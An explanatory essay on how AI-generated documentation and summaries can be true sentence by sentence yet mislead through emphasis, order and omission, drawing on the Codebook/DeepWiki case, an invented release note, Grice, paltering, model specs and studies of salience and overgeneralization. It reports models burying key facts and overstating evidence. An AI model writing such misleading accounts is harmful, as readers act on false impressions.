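# Why AI-written documentation can be technically correct yet misleading in emphasis

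## What it means for accurate documentation to mislead

People read software documentation to learn what a program does, how to install it and what has changed since the last version. Language models can now write it directly from a program's source code. They also write reports on their own work when they run as agents, which read files, run commands and make changes step by step to finish a task. The familiar fault in such text is a false statement, such as an instruction to use an option that doesn't exist. But documentation can also mislead readers when every sentence is true, if minor points come first and take up most of the space while the important one appears near the end or is left out.

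### The Codebook case

Codebook, a spell checker for program code, is a real but imperfect example. It is kept in a public repository, a folder that holds a project's source code and change history. Visitors to a repository usually see its README first, a text file that explains what the project is and how to install it. Codebook works inside code editors, mostly through add-ons called extensions. It began with an editor named Zed, and the README on the project's GitHub page, *Codebook*, still lists Zed first. Over time, volunteers added support for more editors, but not for VS Code, Microsoft's widely used editor.

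DeepWiki, a service that generates documentation from code repositories, had already produced pages about Codebook when the maintainer came across it. According to blopker's *DeepWiki and the loss of control*, those pages recommended a VS Code extension as the primary way to install Codebook. The extension did not work and was not in the VS Code marketplace, where users normally get extensions.

On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, the maintainer complained that DeepWiki's text sections "take implementation details that don't matter and present them to the user" as if the user needed them. Somebody replied that the extension did exist, in a folder with source code and a README that gave installation instructions, and asked whether the maintainer had forgotten starting on it. blopker's assumption that this person works on DeepWiki is a guess. Another commenter thought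 the word "unreleased" in the folder's changelog, the file that lists changes by version, settled the matter, but someone else pointed out that the same file also listed an initial release.

The people who defended DeepWiki were right about the files, and they had a fair point that the mistake was easy to make. A stranger who found that folder through a web search might well have believed the instructions too. But the maintainer had put the unfinished code there expecting hardly anyone to see it, because the main README did not link to it. The maintainer had decided what to show users, and DeepWiki's page undid that decision while staying quite close to the files.

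The documentation was right that the repository held a folder for the extension, with code and instructions in it. But the installation advice was wrong, because nobody who followed it would have ended up with a working spell checker. The documentation left out the extension's status, which can be given in a few words. The README on GitHub now has an entry headed "VS Code (Unreleased)". In a later copy, Docs.rs' *codebook*, the entry opens with "Not yet in the Marketplace."

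According to blopker, every text section also looked fine at first but contained at least one minor factual mistake, and the diagrams made no sense. All of this is one annoyed maintainer's description of one project. Other Hacker News users were impressed when they tried DeepWiki on their own repositories, though one reported the same trouble with unimportant details on every repository they had tried. The case shows that the fault occurs in practice, but not how often.

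### A release note with no false claim in it

For a pure case it is easier to invent one. Neither the backup tool below nor its release note exists.

Before this release, the tool kept every backup until the user deleted it. The new version sets a 30-day limit for everyone who has never chosen one. The first time it starts after the upgrade, it applies that limit to existing backups and permanently deletes any that are older. A user who sets a longer limit before upgrading loses nothing.

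The release also contains nine smaller changes. The release note runs to 200 words and makes ten claims, in this order:

| Order | Claim | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main window has a new colour theme (under the note's only heading) | 38 |
| 2 | The theme follows the computer's light or dark setting | 24 |
| 3 | The progress bar shows the time remaining | 22 |
| 4 | File search matches parts of names | 20 |
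| 5 | Backups of many small files run faster | 21 |
| 6 | The tool starts a new log file every week | 17 |
| 7 | The menus are available in Korean and Portuguese | 15 |
| 8 | Unplugging a drive during a backup no longer causes a crash | 20 |
| 9 | The command-line version has a quiet mode | 17 |
| 10 | "Retention defaults adjusted to 30 days" | 6 |

Suppose the release notes for an upgrade contain ten claims, all true. They start with a new theme and mention only later that upgrading deletes backups more than a month old. Someone with three years of backups reads about the theme, skims the rest, upgrades, and loses everything but the last month.

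*Claim accuracy* measures whether the source supports each statement in a text, taken alone. All ten lines of the release note pass this test. A reviewer could compare them with the code and find nothing to correct, and so could an LLM judge, a language model that scores or labels another model's text.

*Emphasis* is the weight a point gets from its place, length, headings and wording. The theme comes first, has the only heading and takes up 62 of the 200 words, counting the line about light and dark settings. Retention comes last and gets six words. The wording also plays down the retention change, because "adjusted" suggests something small rather than the permanent loss of somebody's files.

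*Omission* means leaving out something the intended reader needs for the decision at hand. Here, a user of the tool is deciding whether to upgrade today and what to do first, so they need to know about the deletion. The note also leaves out many other details, such as which code library draws the progress bar, but these aren't omissions in this sense because no user's decision depends on them.

Emphasis and omission are separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the other. If an editor moves the retention line to the top of the note, the emphasis is much better, but the reader still doesn't learn that upgrading deletes anything. If the editor instead keeps the order and adds a full account of the deletion as an eleventh item at the end, only people who read that far will learn about it.

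*Salience* is how important a piece of information is. One way to measure it is to ask people, and most users of a backup tool would surely rank the deletion above the colour theme. Another is to look at what a language model keeps when space is short. If a model cut the note to a single sentence and kept the theme, the theme was more salient for that model. Much of the misleading emphasis in AI-written documentation comes from differences between these two rankings.

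Finally, *coverage* is the share of the source's important information that the text conveys. For the person with three years of backups, the important information is the handful of facts about retention, and the note conveys only one of them, the new 30-day default.

The six-word line containing "30 days" is true of at least two quite different behaviours. The new default might apply only to people who install the tool for the first time, or it might apply to everybody's existing backups. Some experienced administrators would see "30 days" and get suspicious, but the line serves as a warning only to readers who already know that the second behaviour is possible.

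This also shows that the right emphasis depends on the reader. In the DeepWiki thread on Hacker News, one commenter answered the complaint about implementation details by saying that the pages were for people who want to learn the code and may want to contribute to it, and who therefore need those details. The general point is correct, since the same page can have sound emphasis for a contributor and terrible emphasis for a user. But it is a weaker defence of the Codebook page, because a recommended way to install a spell checker is advice for users.

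### Why readers take order and length as signals

Readers conclude that the theme matters more than the retention change, although the release note doesn't contain that claim. People infer more than is stated from nearly everything others tell them, so these readers aren't being careless.

The standard account comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed that conversation works because speakers cooperate and listeners count on them to do so. He divided cooperation into maxims, of which two matter most here: quantity (give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more) and relation, usually called relevance (say what bears on the matter). Listeners use these expectations to infer things that nobody has said. In Grice's example, a driver is out of petrol, and a passer-by mentions a station around the corner. The passer-by has not said that the station is open, but the driver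 concludes that it is, since the remark would otherwise be no help. Grice called such a conclusion a *conversational implicature*, meaning something a speaker conveys by making a remark in a particular situation, without stating it.

The last line of the release note, "retention defaults adjusted to 30 days", is a far weaker statement than "Upgrading deletes your old backups". Under the maxim of quantity, readers expect a cooperative writer to make the stronger statement if the writer knows it is true and it matters. Since the writer didn't, readers infer that upgrading won't delete their old backups. Linguists after Grice have treated this inference, from a weaker statement to the denial of a stronger one, as a general principle, and it is so routine that hardly anyone notices making it.

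Length suggests importance through Grice's maxims of quantity and relevance together. Reading takes effort, and people assume that a writer who writes 62 words about something thinks it is worth that effort. Order suggests importance less directly, since Grice has no maxim that the most important thing must come first. But many people will only skim the note, so readers would expect a cooperative writer to start with anything more relevant than the new colours.

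Two features of implicature explain why this fault is hard to identify. First, writers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. The passer-by can add that the station closes on Sundays. Similarly, the release note could open by telling users to read the retention item before they upgrade, and the order of the rest would then do little harm. Second, an implicature is not part of what the words literally state. No sentence in the note states the reader's false belief ("nothing here will delete my files"), so a checker has no sentence to mark as wrong.

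Readers who rely on a document's emphasis assume that somebody weighed the points before writing them down. With generated text, that may not have happened, or the standard used may be one that no user shares. But a smooth paragraph gives readers no reason to drop the assumption.

### Paltering, and the same effect without intent

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines *paltering* as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". For example, a seller whose car has a history of engine trouble might answer a question about mechanical problems by saying that the car ran well yesterday in the freezing cold. The paper distinguishes paltering from lying by omission, which is passively leaving out relevant information, and from lying by commission, which is making false statements. Rogers, a behavioural scientist, said in the Harvard Gazette's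 *Deceiving with the truth* (2014) that the palterer "knowingly leads the listener to a false conclusion".

The word "knowingly" matters for the release note. A product manager who knew about the deletion, worried that it would put people off upgrading, and led with the theme for that reason would be paltering and also lying by omission. A writer who followed the order of a list of code changes, with no idea what the retention change does to existing backups, could produce an identical note and do the same damage. But the second writer wouldn't be paltering, because they wouldn't be knowingly leading anyone to a false conclusion.

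Nobody can tell the two apart by reading the text, but they need different remedies. The product manager needs a different motive or a boss who objects, while the second writer needs better information about what the change does, or a reader who asks the right question before the note goes out.

If a language model wrote the note, the user with the missing backups doesn't need to know whether it intended to mislead. It makes sense to keep "paltering" for cases with evidence of intent and to describe the rest by their effect, which anyone can examine without a theory of what goes on inside a model.

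### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's written standards for its Claude models cover text that is true but misleading. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that Claude should never try to create false impressions, including through "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis, misleading implicature". "Implicature" is Grice's term.

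That covers the product manager's note exactly. It covers the other writer's note much less well, because Askell and colleagues define deception as an *attempt* to create false beliefs that the person has not consented to and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. A model that buries the retention change without any such aim has not broken this rule. It may have failed in a separate duty to be forthright, which means volunteering information the user would want. Askell and colleagues call this duty weak and the duty not to deceive stronger. Other considerations can outweigh the duty to be forthright, including that a piece of information is not useful enough to include. A model could therefore leave the deletion out of the note because it honestly misjudged how useful that information was.

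Any text shorter than its source has to leave something out. Claude's constitution accepts this and objects only to selection meant to create a false belief. For example, if someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether anything could have been done, Claude should not simply say no, but it may emphasize how much clearer things look in hindsight.

Intent is also part of the test in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 edition), where "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth" counts as a lie of omission. The *Model Spec* lists selective emphasis separately, alongside concealing relevant facts, under a rule against steering users in pursuit of an agenda. Under another rule, for topics on which people disagree, the assistant should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it.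 That rule directly governs emphasis, though OpenAI wrote it for contested opinions rather than for release notes.

These are statements of aim. Askell and colleagues warn in their preface that Claude's behaviour might not always match them, and Guo and Wolfe (2026) call OpenAI's document a "north star" in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

One passage in the *Model Spec* fits the invented release note better than any of the rules about deception, and it applies regardless of intent. OpenAI asks the assistant there to be forthright about anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential, including side effects of its advice or actions that the request did not clearly imply. When there is a lot to report, the assistant should put the key points first and offer the detail on request. A model following this guidance would open the release note with the deletion and mention the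 colour theme later.

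## How language models choose what to include

A language model that writes a release note from fifty code changes has to drop some, shorten others and put one first. If the user doesn't say which changes matter, the choice depends on whatever ranking the model picked up in training. Nobody wrote that ranking down, so researchers have to infer it from what the model does.

One way to study what a language model chooses to include is to give it less and less space and see what it leaves out. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes et al., 2025) did this with summaries of scientific texts and meetings. The study didn't test software documentation, so its results apply there only by analogy, but the analogy is fairly close because a release note is a kind of summary.

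### Shrinking summaries to see what survives

The researchers assumed that a model short of space drops the least important information first, so they asked each model to summarize the same document in up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. A point that appears in the 10-word summary ranks very high for that model, while one that appears only in the 200-word summary ranks as a detail.

To compare hundreds of documents, the researchers needed a common list of topics, which they wrote as questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o read summaries of all five lengths and proposed questions that most documents of the same kind would answer. For clinical trials, one was "What was the main intervention used in the study?" Many of the proposed questions were duplicates in different words, so the researchers grouped them by meaning, partly with software and partly by hand, and kept one from each group. That left 21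 questions for clinical trials and between 10 and 14 for each of the other kinds of text.

Next, a smaller model answered every question from the full document, which gave a reference answer. It then split each reference answer into *atomic claims*, the smallest statements that someone can check as true or false on their own. Another model decided for each claim whether the summary *entails* it, meaning that the claim must be true if the summary is. The share of claims that the summary entails is the question's *answerability*:

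$$f(t,s) = \frac{1}{|A_t|} \sum_{a \in A_t} e(a,s)$$

Here $t$ is the question, $s$ is the summary, and $A_t$ is the set of claims in the reference answer. The function $e(a,s)$ equals 1 if the summary entails claim $a$ and 0 if it doesn't.

For the backup tool's invented release note, one question might be "What does this version change about how long the tool keeps backups?" The reference answer might contain four claims: the tool now has a 30-day limit, the limit applies to existing backups, the tool permanently deletes older ones, and users can prevent this by setting a longer limit first. The line "Retention defaults adjusted to 30 days" entails only the first, so the note scores 0.25.

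Adding the other three claims at the bottom of the note would raise the score to 1, because answerability measures what a text includes, regardless of placement.

For each summary length, the researchers averaged each question's scores over all the documents that contained an answer. They call the result *observed* salience because it is based on the model's summaries rather than its ratings of importance.

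Researchers tested 13 models on four kinds of technical text: 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers, and 90 meeting transcripts of about 10,800 words each. The newest model was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose texts that people rarely summarize so that the models would have few examples to imitate.

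The models had a clear order of priorities. For clinical trials, the focus of the study and the patients' condition appeared even in 10-word summaries, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared in summaries of 100 words or more. The models didn't drop a topic just because it was rare. Only 26% of the trial abstracts covered adverse effects, but the models kept that information fairly consistently when it was there.

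Different models also tended to keep similar information. Models from the same family didn't reliably agree more than models from different families, and the bigger and newer models made choices closer to those of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. If this holds for documentation, a second model used as an editor could easily overlook the same things as the first.

### What experts would have kept

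Trienes and colleagues then asked 18 experts to rate how important each question was for a summary in their field, from 1 (leave it out) to 5 (one of the first things to include). Three physicians rated the questions about clinical trials, and five experts rated each of the other sets. The models rated the same questions under nearly the same instructions.

The comparisons use rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and around 0 when they are unrelated. A model's observed salience barely changed from one run to the next, with an average correlation of 0.98. It correlated much less with the model's own ratings (0.33) and even less with the experts' ratings (0.24).

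The 0.98 is less impressive than it sounds, since randomly generated summaries scored 0.92 on the same test. Averaging over so many documents presumably evens out the differences between runs. In a stricter, claim-by-claim comparison, the runs were still quite consistent, with agreement of about 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The statistical results of clinical trials illustrate the gap between models and experts. All three physicians rated their importance 5 out of 5. The models rated it 4.0 when asked directly, but their summaries often left the results out, and this behaviour converted to only 2.5 on the same scale.

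In astrophysics the gap was in the other direction, with the broader context of a study scoring 4.6 in model behaviour but only 2.4 with the experts. Two of the experts said it wasn't relevant because expert readers would fill it in themselves. A release note that opened with a paragraph on why backups are useful would likewise tell readers what they already know.

GPT-4o had one of the widest gaps between how it rated the importance of information and what it included in its summaries. Its direct ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.53, but its summaries correlated at only 0.25. This gap is a reason to ask a model for the important points before asking it to write the text.

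A serious objection is that the experts didn't agree with each other either. The table compares the average agreement between two experts in the same field with how well the models' summaries and random summaries matched the experts.

| Kind of text | Between experts | Models and experts | Random summaries and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcripts | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Clinical trials | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
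| Related work in computational linguistics | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Discussions in astrophysics | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

In astrophysics, the models were slightly closer to the experts than the experts were to one another, so it would be odd to call that result a failure of the models. In computational linguistics, the two figures are nearly the same. Across all four fields, random summaries scored 0.22 and the models scored 0.24, so the average is very little evidence for or against the models' ability to judge what is important.

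Clinical trials provide the best evidence of a real mismatch between models and experts. The physicians agreed with each other fairly well, while the models matched them no better than random text did, although there were only three physicians. The results for meetings are mixed. Four of the models scored between 0.51 and 0.59, nearly as high as the experts' agreement with each other, but the average across all the models tested was much lower.

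Trienes and colleagues warn against treating their expert ratings as a gold standard. The experts rated questions rather than writing summaries, and what people include in a summary may differ from what they say they value. The instructions also assumed a "typical reader" in each field, although readers differ in what they know and need. The five astrophysicists gave a study's broader context scores of 1, 1, 3, 3 and 4, and it is hard to see how a model could have satisfied them all.

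As with the Codebook page, the right emphasis depends on the reader, but only partly. The astrophysicists agreed least of all the groups, yet each gave the main findings a 4 or a 5. Deleting users' backups seems much closer to the main findings than to the broader context. People can disagree about most of a ranking and still agree about the few items at the top, which are the ones a misleading document buries.

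### Newer models against human writers

All the models in that study are now old. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that were current in spring 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It compared their summaries with human ones of Chinese novels, science news, groups of news articles, recorded research talks and EU laws.

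Three trained crowd workers judged each set of summaries without knowing who or what had written them. Human summaries ranked above each model's in 66% to 90% of the comparisons. They also scored higher on informativeness and on faithfulness to the source, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale. But the workers preferred GPT and Claude to the human writers on coherence.

The human summaries were more informative even though they were shorter relative to their sources, which suggests that the writers chose content better or packed it more tightly. The result doesn't seem to come from models having seen the old summaries in training, because the human lead grew when the researchers commissioned new ones.

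This supports the idea that models still select content less well than people, but it doesn't repeat the length-budget experiment, and an informativeness score mixes selection with density and detail. The raters' high agreement should also be treated with some caution, because the researchers excluded anyone whose scores differed too much from everyone else's. That is normal quality control, but it makes honest disagreement about what matters harder to see.

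Liu and colleagues also tried the remedy that GPT-4o's ratings suggest. They told the models to list the three to five most important claims in the source, find evidence for each, and only then write the summary. On 120 documents, this cut the human win rate for informativeness from 71% to 66%. Having the models check their drafts for errors and missing key claims cut it only to 69%. Both methods narrowed the gap, but people stayed well ahead.

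The study didn't cover summaries of code, but it cites work from 2024 which found that models and human programmers focus on very different parts of a program when they summarize it.

### The place of a point in the source

Where a fact appears in the input can also affect whether the model keeps it. Trienes and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that summarization models favour material near the beginning or end of a document. If the change that deletes old backups is number 27 in a list of fifty, the model could leave it out even though it is important. It is uncertain how much of this bias remains in current models, since they can handle far longer inputs than many models from that time.

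More recently, Liu and colleagues found that in all five of their datasets, models followed the order of the source more closely than human writers did. The human writers were more willing to rearrange the material to suit their story or argument. This effect is separate from how evenly a model uses its input, because a model can use every part equally and still present the material in its original order.

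Release notes can mislead readers if a model keeps the order of the code changes it was given. Those changes are usually listed by date, so a new colour theme may come first only because somebody finished it first, but readers will still take its position as a sign of importance.

### Lost qualifiers in scientific summaries

Models also select what to include within a single sentence. A scientific finding usually comes with conditions, such as who took part in the study and how long it lasted, and a model's summary can leave out these conditions when it reports the finding.

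One abstract used in a 2025 test reported that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group. The summary omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26-week period, so a reader could easily mistake the result for a general recommendation.

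Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their sources, 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from leading journals. They checked whether the summaries broadened the original conclusions by extending a statement about the people in a study to a whole category, changing a result from the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into advice.

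The most common problem was *generics*, which are statements about whole categories. A follow-up paper, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025), gives the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events". This doesn't specify how many people benefit, so different readers can assume different numbers.

Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries as in the abstracts they summarized, though the models differed widely. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries had a broad conclusion after a simple request for a summary, and after a request that also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

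| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee found no statistically significant difference between the Claude models and the abstracts, but the difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet only narrowly missed significance. It had a broad conclusion in 40 summaries, twice as many as the abstracts.

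When an abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers, DeepSeek's summary changed this to "is associated". The new wording is broader but no shorter, so lack of space can't fully explain such changes. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training on human ratings favours confident answers that seem to apply widely.

Experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, had also summarized the 100 medical articles. Their summaries did not draw significantly broader conclusions than the articles did, while those by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had almost five times the experts' odds of containing a broad conclusion.

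In the blog post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch accepts these findings but disputes what they mean. He argues that abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper and that readers expect some interpretation in a summary. The study counts every step beyond the original wording as an error, whether or not the evidence would justify it. He also tried the prompts on the study itself with newer versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and didn't reliably get the same kinds of generalization. He calls this check anecdotal, which is fair because it covered only one paper.

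His objection is convincing for changes of tense, which many readers would hardly notice. It is less convincing for dulaglutide, because a doctor needs to know that the trial lasted 26 weeks and compared the drug only with a placebo. The expert digest also shows that writers can summarize a trial without broadening its conclusions, at least for other doctors.

The sources may be changing too. *SciZoom* (2026), a study of machine-learning papers, found that cautious words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in abstracts after language models became common. Authors' use of models that remove cautious wording could explain the drop, but habits in the field could also have changed for other reasons.

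Some newer models have the opposite fault and add qualifications that their input doesn't support. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise 77 paragraphs from papers written before ChatGPT existed, so that the paragraphs would hold up under peer review. In paragraphs about results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra added 1.30 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, compared with a rate of 0.04 in the original paragraphs.

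Astra left out the extra qualifications when asked only to polish the text, but restored most of them when asked for scientific accuracy. Most 2025 models did the reverse, although they were summarizing papers rather than revising paragraphs. Two PhD students checked Astra's revisions against the full papers and found that most of the added qualifications were redundant. When Astra withdrew a claim altogether, however, it was usually correcting a real overstatement.

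Unnecessary warnings also distort emphasis. If each of the ten changes in a release note carries a warning that it may behave differently on some computers, a warning about deleted backups no longer stands out.

Language models still overstate evidence. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied systems that search many documents and write a report with citations. For each main conclusion, one agent searched the cited documents for support, while another looked for limits and counterevidence. An LLM judge then scored how far the conclusion overstated the evidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5.

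A score of 3 or more means a material overstatement. Depending on the question set, 23% to 32% of the conclusions by two GPT-5.6 models scored that high, compared with 45% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claude had stayed closest to its sources in the 2025 test, so staying close to the source when summarizing single abstracts doesn't guarantee the same accuracy with many sources.

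Some of these overstatements may occur because the model never read the relevant qualifiers, rather than because it selected what to leave out. Luna, one of the GPT-5.6 models, opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Singha Roy and colleagues found that working with the full documents can reduce the problem.

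## What a code repository does not tell the model

Even a language model with excellent judgement could put the warning about deleted backups where readers would miss it if it had no information about the people who use the backup tool. The code would show that old backups are deleted after the upgrade, but probably not that many users keep backups for years, or that an earlier change to the same setting led to hundreds of angry emails. A technical writer at the company would know these things or could ask somebody. A documentation generator usually gets only the repository, so it has to infer what matters from the files.

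### How CodeWiki turns code into pages

DeepWiki is a closed commercial product, so outsiders can't see how it decides what to write about. *CodeWiki* (Hoang, Le-Anh and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system that is easier to study, an open-source generator that documents whole repositories and supports seven programming languages. The paper measures how much of the content of a project's official documentation the generated pages cover, a kind of scoring discussed in a later section. The paper doesn't measure how much space each part of a program receives, so every point about space below is an inference from the system's design.

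CodeWiki starts by parsing the code, or analysing its grammar, to find its components. These are mainly functions, which are named pieces of code that do one job, and classes, which group related functions and data. In the backup tool, the function that deletes old backups would be a component. The new 30-day limit probably wouldn't be, since it may be only a number inside a function. CodeWiki works from a single snapshot of the code, so its list of components wouldn't show that the last version had no limit. Hoang and colleagues list documenting a project across versions as future work.

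Next, CodeWiki connects the components in a *dependency graph*, with an arrow from each component to any other it uses. One component can depend on another in several ways, but CodeWiki turns them all into the same kind of arrow so that one method works for every language. A call that deletes somebody's files therefore looks the same in the graph as a call that changes a colour.

The graph also provides the starting points for the documentation. CodeWiki treats components with no arrows pointing to them as entry points, the places where users or other programs start using the software. Nothing inside a program usually needs to call a command that a user types, so such a command has no incoming arrows, whether thousands of people run it every day or everybody has forgotten it. The graph can't distinguish these cases because it contains no information about use outside the repository.

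CodeWiki then groups related components into modules and splits the larger modules into smaller ones, producing a tree. To keep the input short, it uses the components' identifiers at this stage rather than their code. Names could therefore affect how components are grouped. This is a risk in old projects, where a function may have kept its name after its behaviour changed. One maintainer of open-source projects reported that DeepWiki had several times made convincing false statements for this reason.

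The amount of code probably has its greatest effect on space in the documentation at the next step, when each module at the bottom of the tree gets its own agent to document it. CodeWiki limits each of these modules to 32,768 tokens, the words and pieces of words that models process. A module with 100,000 tokens of code would need at least four parts, each with its own agent. The function that deletes old backups might take 300 tokens and would have to share an agent with its neighbours.

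Complicated code is likely to get more space too. An agent can pass parts of its module to further agents, down to three levels, based partly on how many paths run through the code and how deeply its conditions are nested. Code that deletes a file is usually very simple, so it is less likely to get this extra space.

CodeWiki's agents can read all the code in their modules and follow dependencies into other parts of the program. When a component belongs to another module, CodeWiki links to its description instead of repeating it. This avoids duplication, but a reader who doesn't follow the link misses any warning on the linked page.

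CodeWiki writes the overview last. To summarize each larger module, a model receives the pages about the module's parts, the module tree and the dependency data. It repeats this level by level until it has summarized the whole repository. Hoang and colleagues don't list the source code among the inputs for these summaries, so if the storage page leaves out the deletion, the overview probably can't include it, however important it is.

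A fact also has to get through several rounds of selection to reach the overview. If there are three independent rounds and each keeps a particular fact 80% of the time, the fact reaches the overview with a probability of $0.8^3$, or about 51%. The 80% is invented, and real rounds wouldn't be independent, because a fact that seems important once is likely to seem important again. But the overview is presumably the page most people read first, and it goes through the most rounds of selection.

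One programmer's experience with DeepWiki fits the idea that larger pieces of code get more space in the documentation. In its pages on LLVM, a large collection of tools for building compilers, the programmer found that nearly everything with its own page seemed to be a file of around 30,000 lines. The overview left out InstCombine, which the programmer considers one of the most important parts. The programmer guessed that this was because InstCombine's developers had split its roughly 40,000 lines among files of 4,000 to 5,000 lines each. CodeWiki might not make the same mistake, since it groups code by module rather than by file, but it would still tend to give more space to larger modules.

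### What the files often leave out

A feature's code often doesn't show whether the feature is released, experimental, unsupported or deprecated, which means that the developers advise people to stop using it. Unfinished code can look just like finished code, as with Codebook's VS Code extension. Many projects mark deprecated functions, and changelogs help, but developers rarely go back to label an experiment they stopped working on.

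Code also shows what a program does but not why. The backup tool's limit might be 30 days because of storage costs, a privacy law, or somebody's choice of a round number. An administrator who wants to raise it needs to know the reason, since exceeding a limit set by a privacy law could get the company into legal trouble. The reason is often in a discussion thread or in the memory of whoever made the change. One DeepWiki user suggested that the service should also read the discussions where developers report and debate problems. That would probably help, although large projects have a huge number of them.

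A repository also usually doesn't show how many people use a feature or how serious a mistake would be. In the code, a wrong colour and a wrong retention limit are both just wrong values. The people who answer support requests know the difference, but their records are normally in another system, which the generator never reads.

A repository doesn't show who will read its documentation. Hoang and colleagues point out that documentation has to serve both people who want an overview and developers who need details, but CodeWiki writes one set of pages for everybody. In a small blind trial, they asked a business analyst, an AI researcher and a software engineer to choose between CodeWiki's and DeepWiki's documentation for three projects. All three readers preferred CodeWiki's for one project but disagreed about the other two. Their different needs are an obvious possible reason, but nine judgements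 are far too few to confirm it.

### LibreOffice and Buck

Sometimes the repository does contain the missing fact, but in a place that gives it little weight. For example, DeepWiki's page about the build system of LibreOffice, a free office suite, included a tool called Buck. A build system is the set of tools that turns source code into a working program. Someone who appeared to speak for the project complained that newcomers were finding the page, and wrote that LibreOffice had never used Buck as a build system. Other programmers replied that the repository had several Buck files in its top folder.

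Those files have been there since 2015, when Ostrovsky's *Add build toolchain to upload LibreOffice API to Maven Central* added Buck for a narrow purpose. Buck packages the source code and reference documentation for LibreOffice's Java interface. It can then upload them, along with the interface itself, to Maven Central, a public collection from which Java programmers download code. A developer has to first build LibreOffice in the normal way with a different tool, GNU make.

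The complaint was therefore right about what matters to a newcomer, who can compile and run LibreOffice without installing Buck. Taken literally, it was slightly too strong, because Buck is a build tool and the project did adopt it for a secondary task. A page could describe both tools accurately and still mislead readers by presenting them as equally important.

Ostrovsky put three of the Buck files in the top folder, where people expect to find the most important parts of a project. The main one had 59 lines and no comment about its purpose. It listed six Java packages as "prebuilt", which implied that some other tool had to build them first. The explanation was in a 373-line README two folders down. A later copy of that README in LibreOffice's source code still has the step "Build LibreOffice as usually" before the Buck commands.

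The age of the files wouldn't have settled the matter either, because somebody had updated the main Buck file only two months before the discussion. One person suggested adding a comment to explain the file's purpose, and someone then submitted one.

Whether DeepWiki or the project was at fault is partly a matter of opinion. Some people in the discussion pointed out that a careful human newcomer could have made the same mistake. But the explanation was in the repository, and a tool that offers to explain a project to newcomers should be better than they are at finding it. DeepWiki may also have read the README and the model gave it too little weight, in which case the problem was selection rather than missing information.

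### An accurate description of the wrong rule

In the LibreOffice case, a more thorough search would have found the answer. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) created a case where no search of the code could find it.

Arman and Molybog wrote a small *policy engine*, a program that decides whether someone is allowed to do something. Its code checks a list of rules in order and applies the first one that matches. But under the intended behaviour, which they call the contract, the rule with the highest priority should win, and if two rules have the same priority, one that denies access should beat one that allows it.

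Suppose a low-priority rule lets everyone at a company open a folder, and a high-priority rule keeps contractors out. If the low-priority rule comes first in the list, the existing code lets a contractor open the folder, even though the contract doesn't allow it.

Arman and Molybog asked an agent to add a function that follows the contract regardless of the order of the rules. The agent ran on Flash-lite, a small model they chose so that success would depend on the documentation rather than the model's ability. In one condition, the documentation came from OpenWiki, an open-source tool that documents repositories for coding agents. It correctly stated that the engine processes rules in the order it receives them and doesn't use priority. In another condition, Arman and Molybog wrote the description by hand and included the contract.

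| Documentation | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 4 |
| OpenWiki | 0 of 4 |
| Hand-written description with the contract | 4 of 4 |

OpenWiki's documentation was accurate but no more useful for this task than no documentation. It also supported the wrong answer, because it described the existing behaviour without any sign that somebody had intended something else.

This was a single task with four attempts in each condition, and Arman and Molybog designed the code so that nobody could work out the contract from it. No tool could have passed using the code alone, including the description writer they built for the same paper. The result is therefore weak evidence about OpenWiki's quality, but it clearly shows that accuracy about the code can't replace knowledge of what the code is for.

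A person might have learned more from OpenWiki's description than the agent did. An administrator who had assumed that priorities counted would read that the engine ignores them and realize that something was wrong. But as with the "30 days" line in the release note, the description helps only readers who already know what to look for.

Arman and Molybog got the same result with two more small programs that had hidden contracts. For each of the three programs, adding a description that stated the contract raised the agent's success from none of three attempts to all three. When a description only restated readable code, the agent succeeded with or without it.

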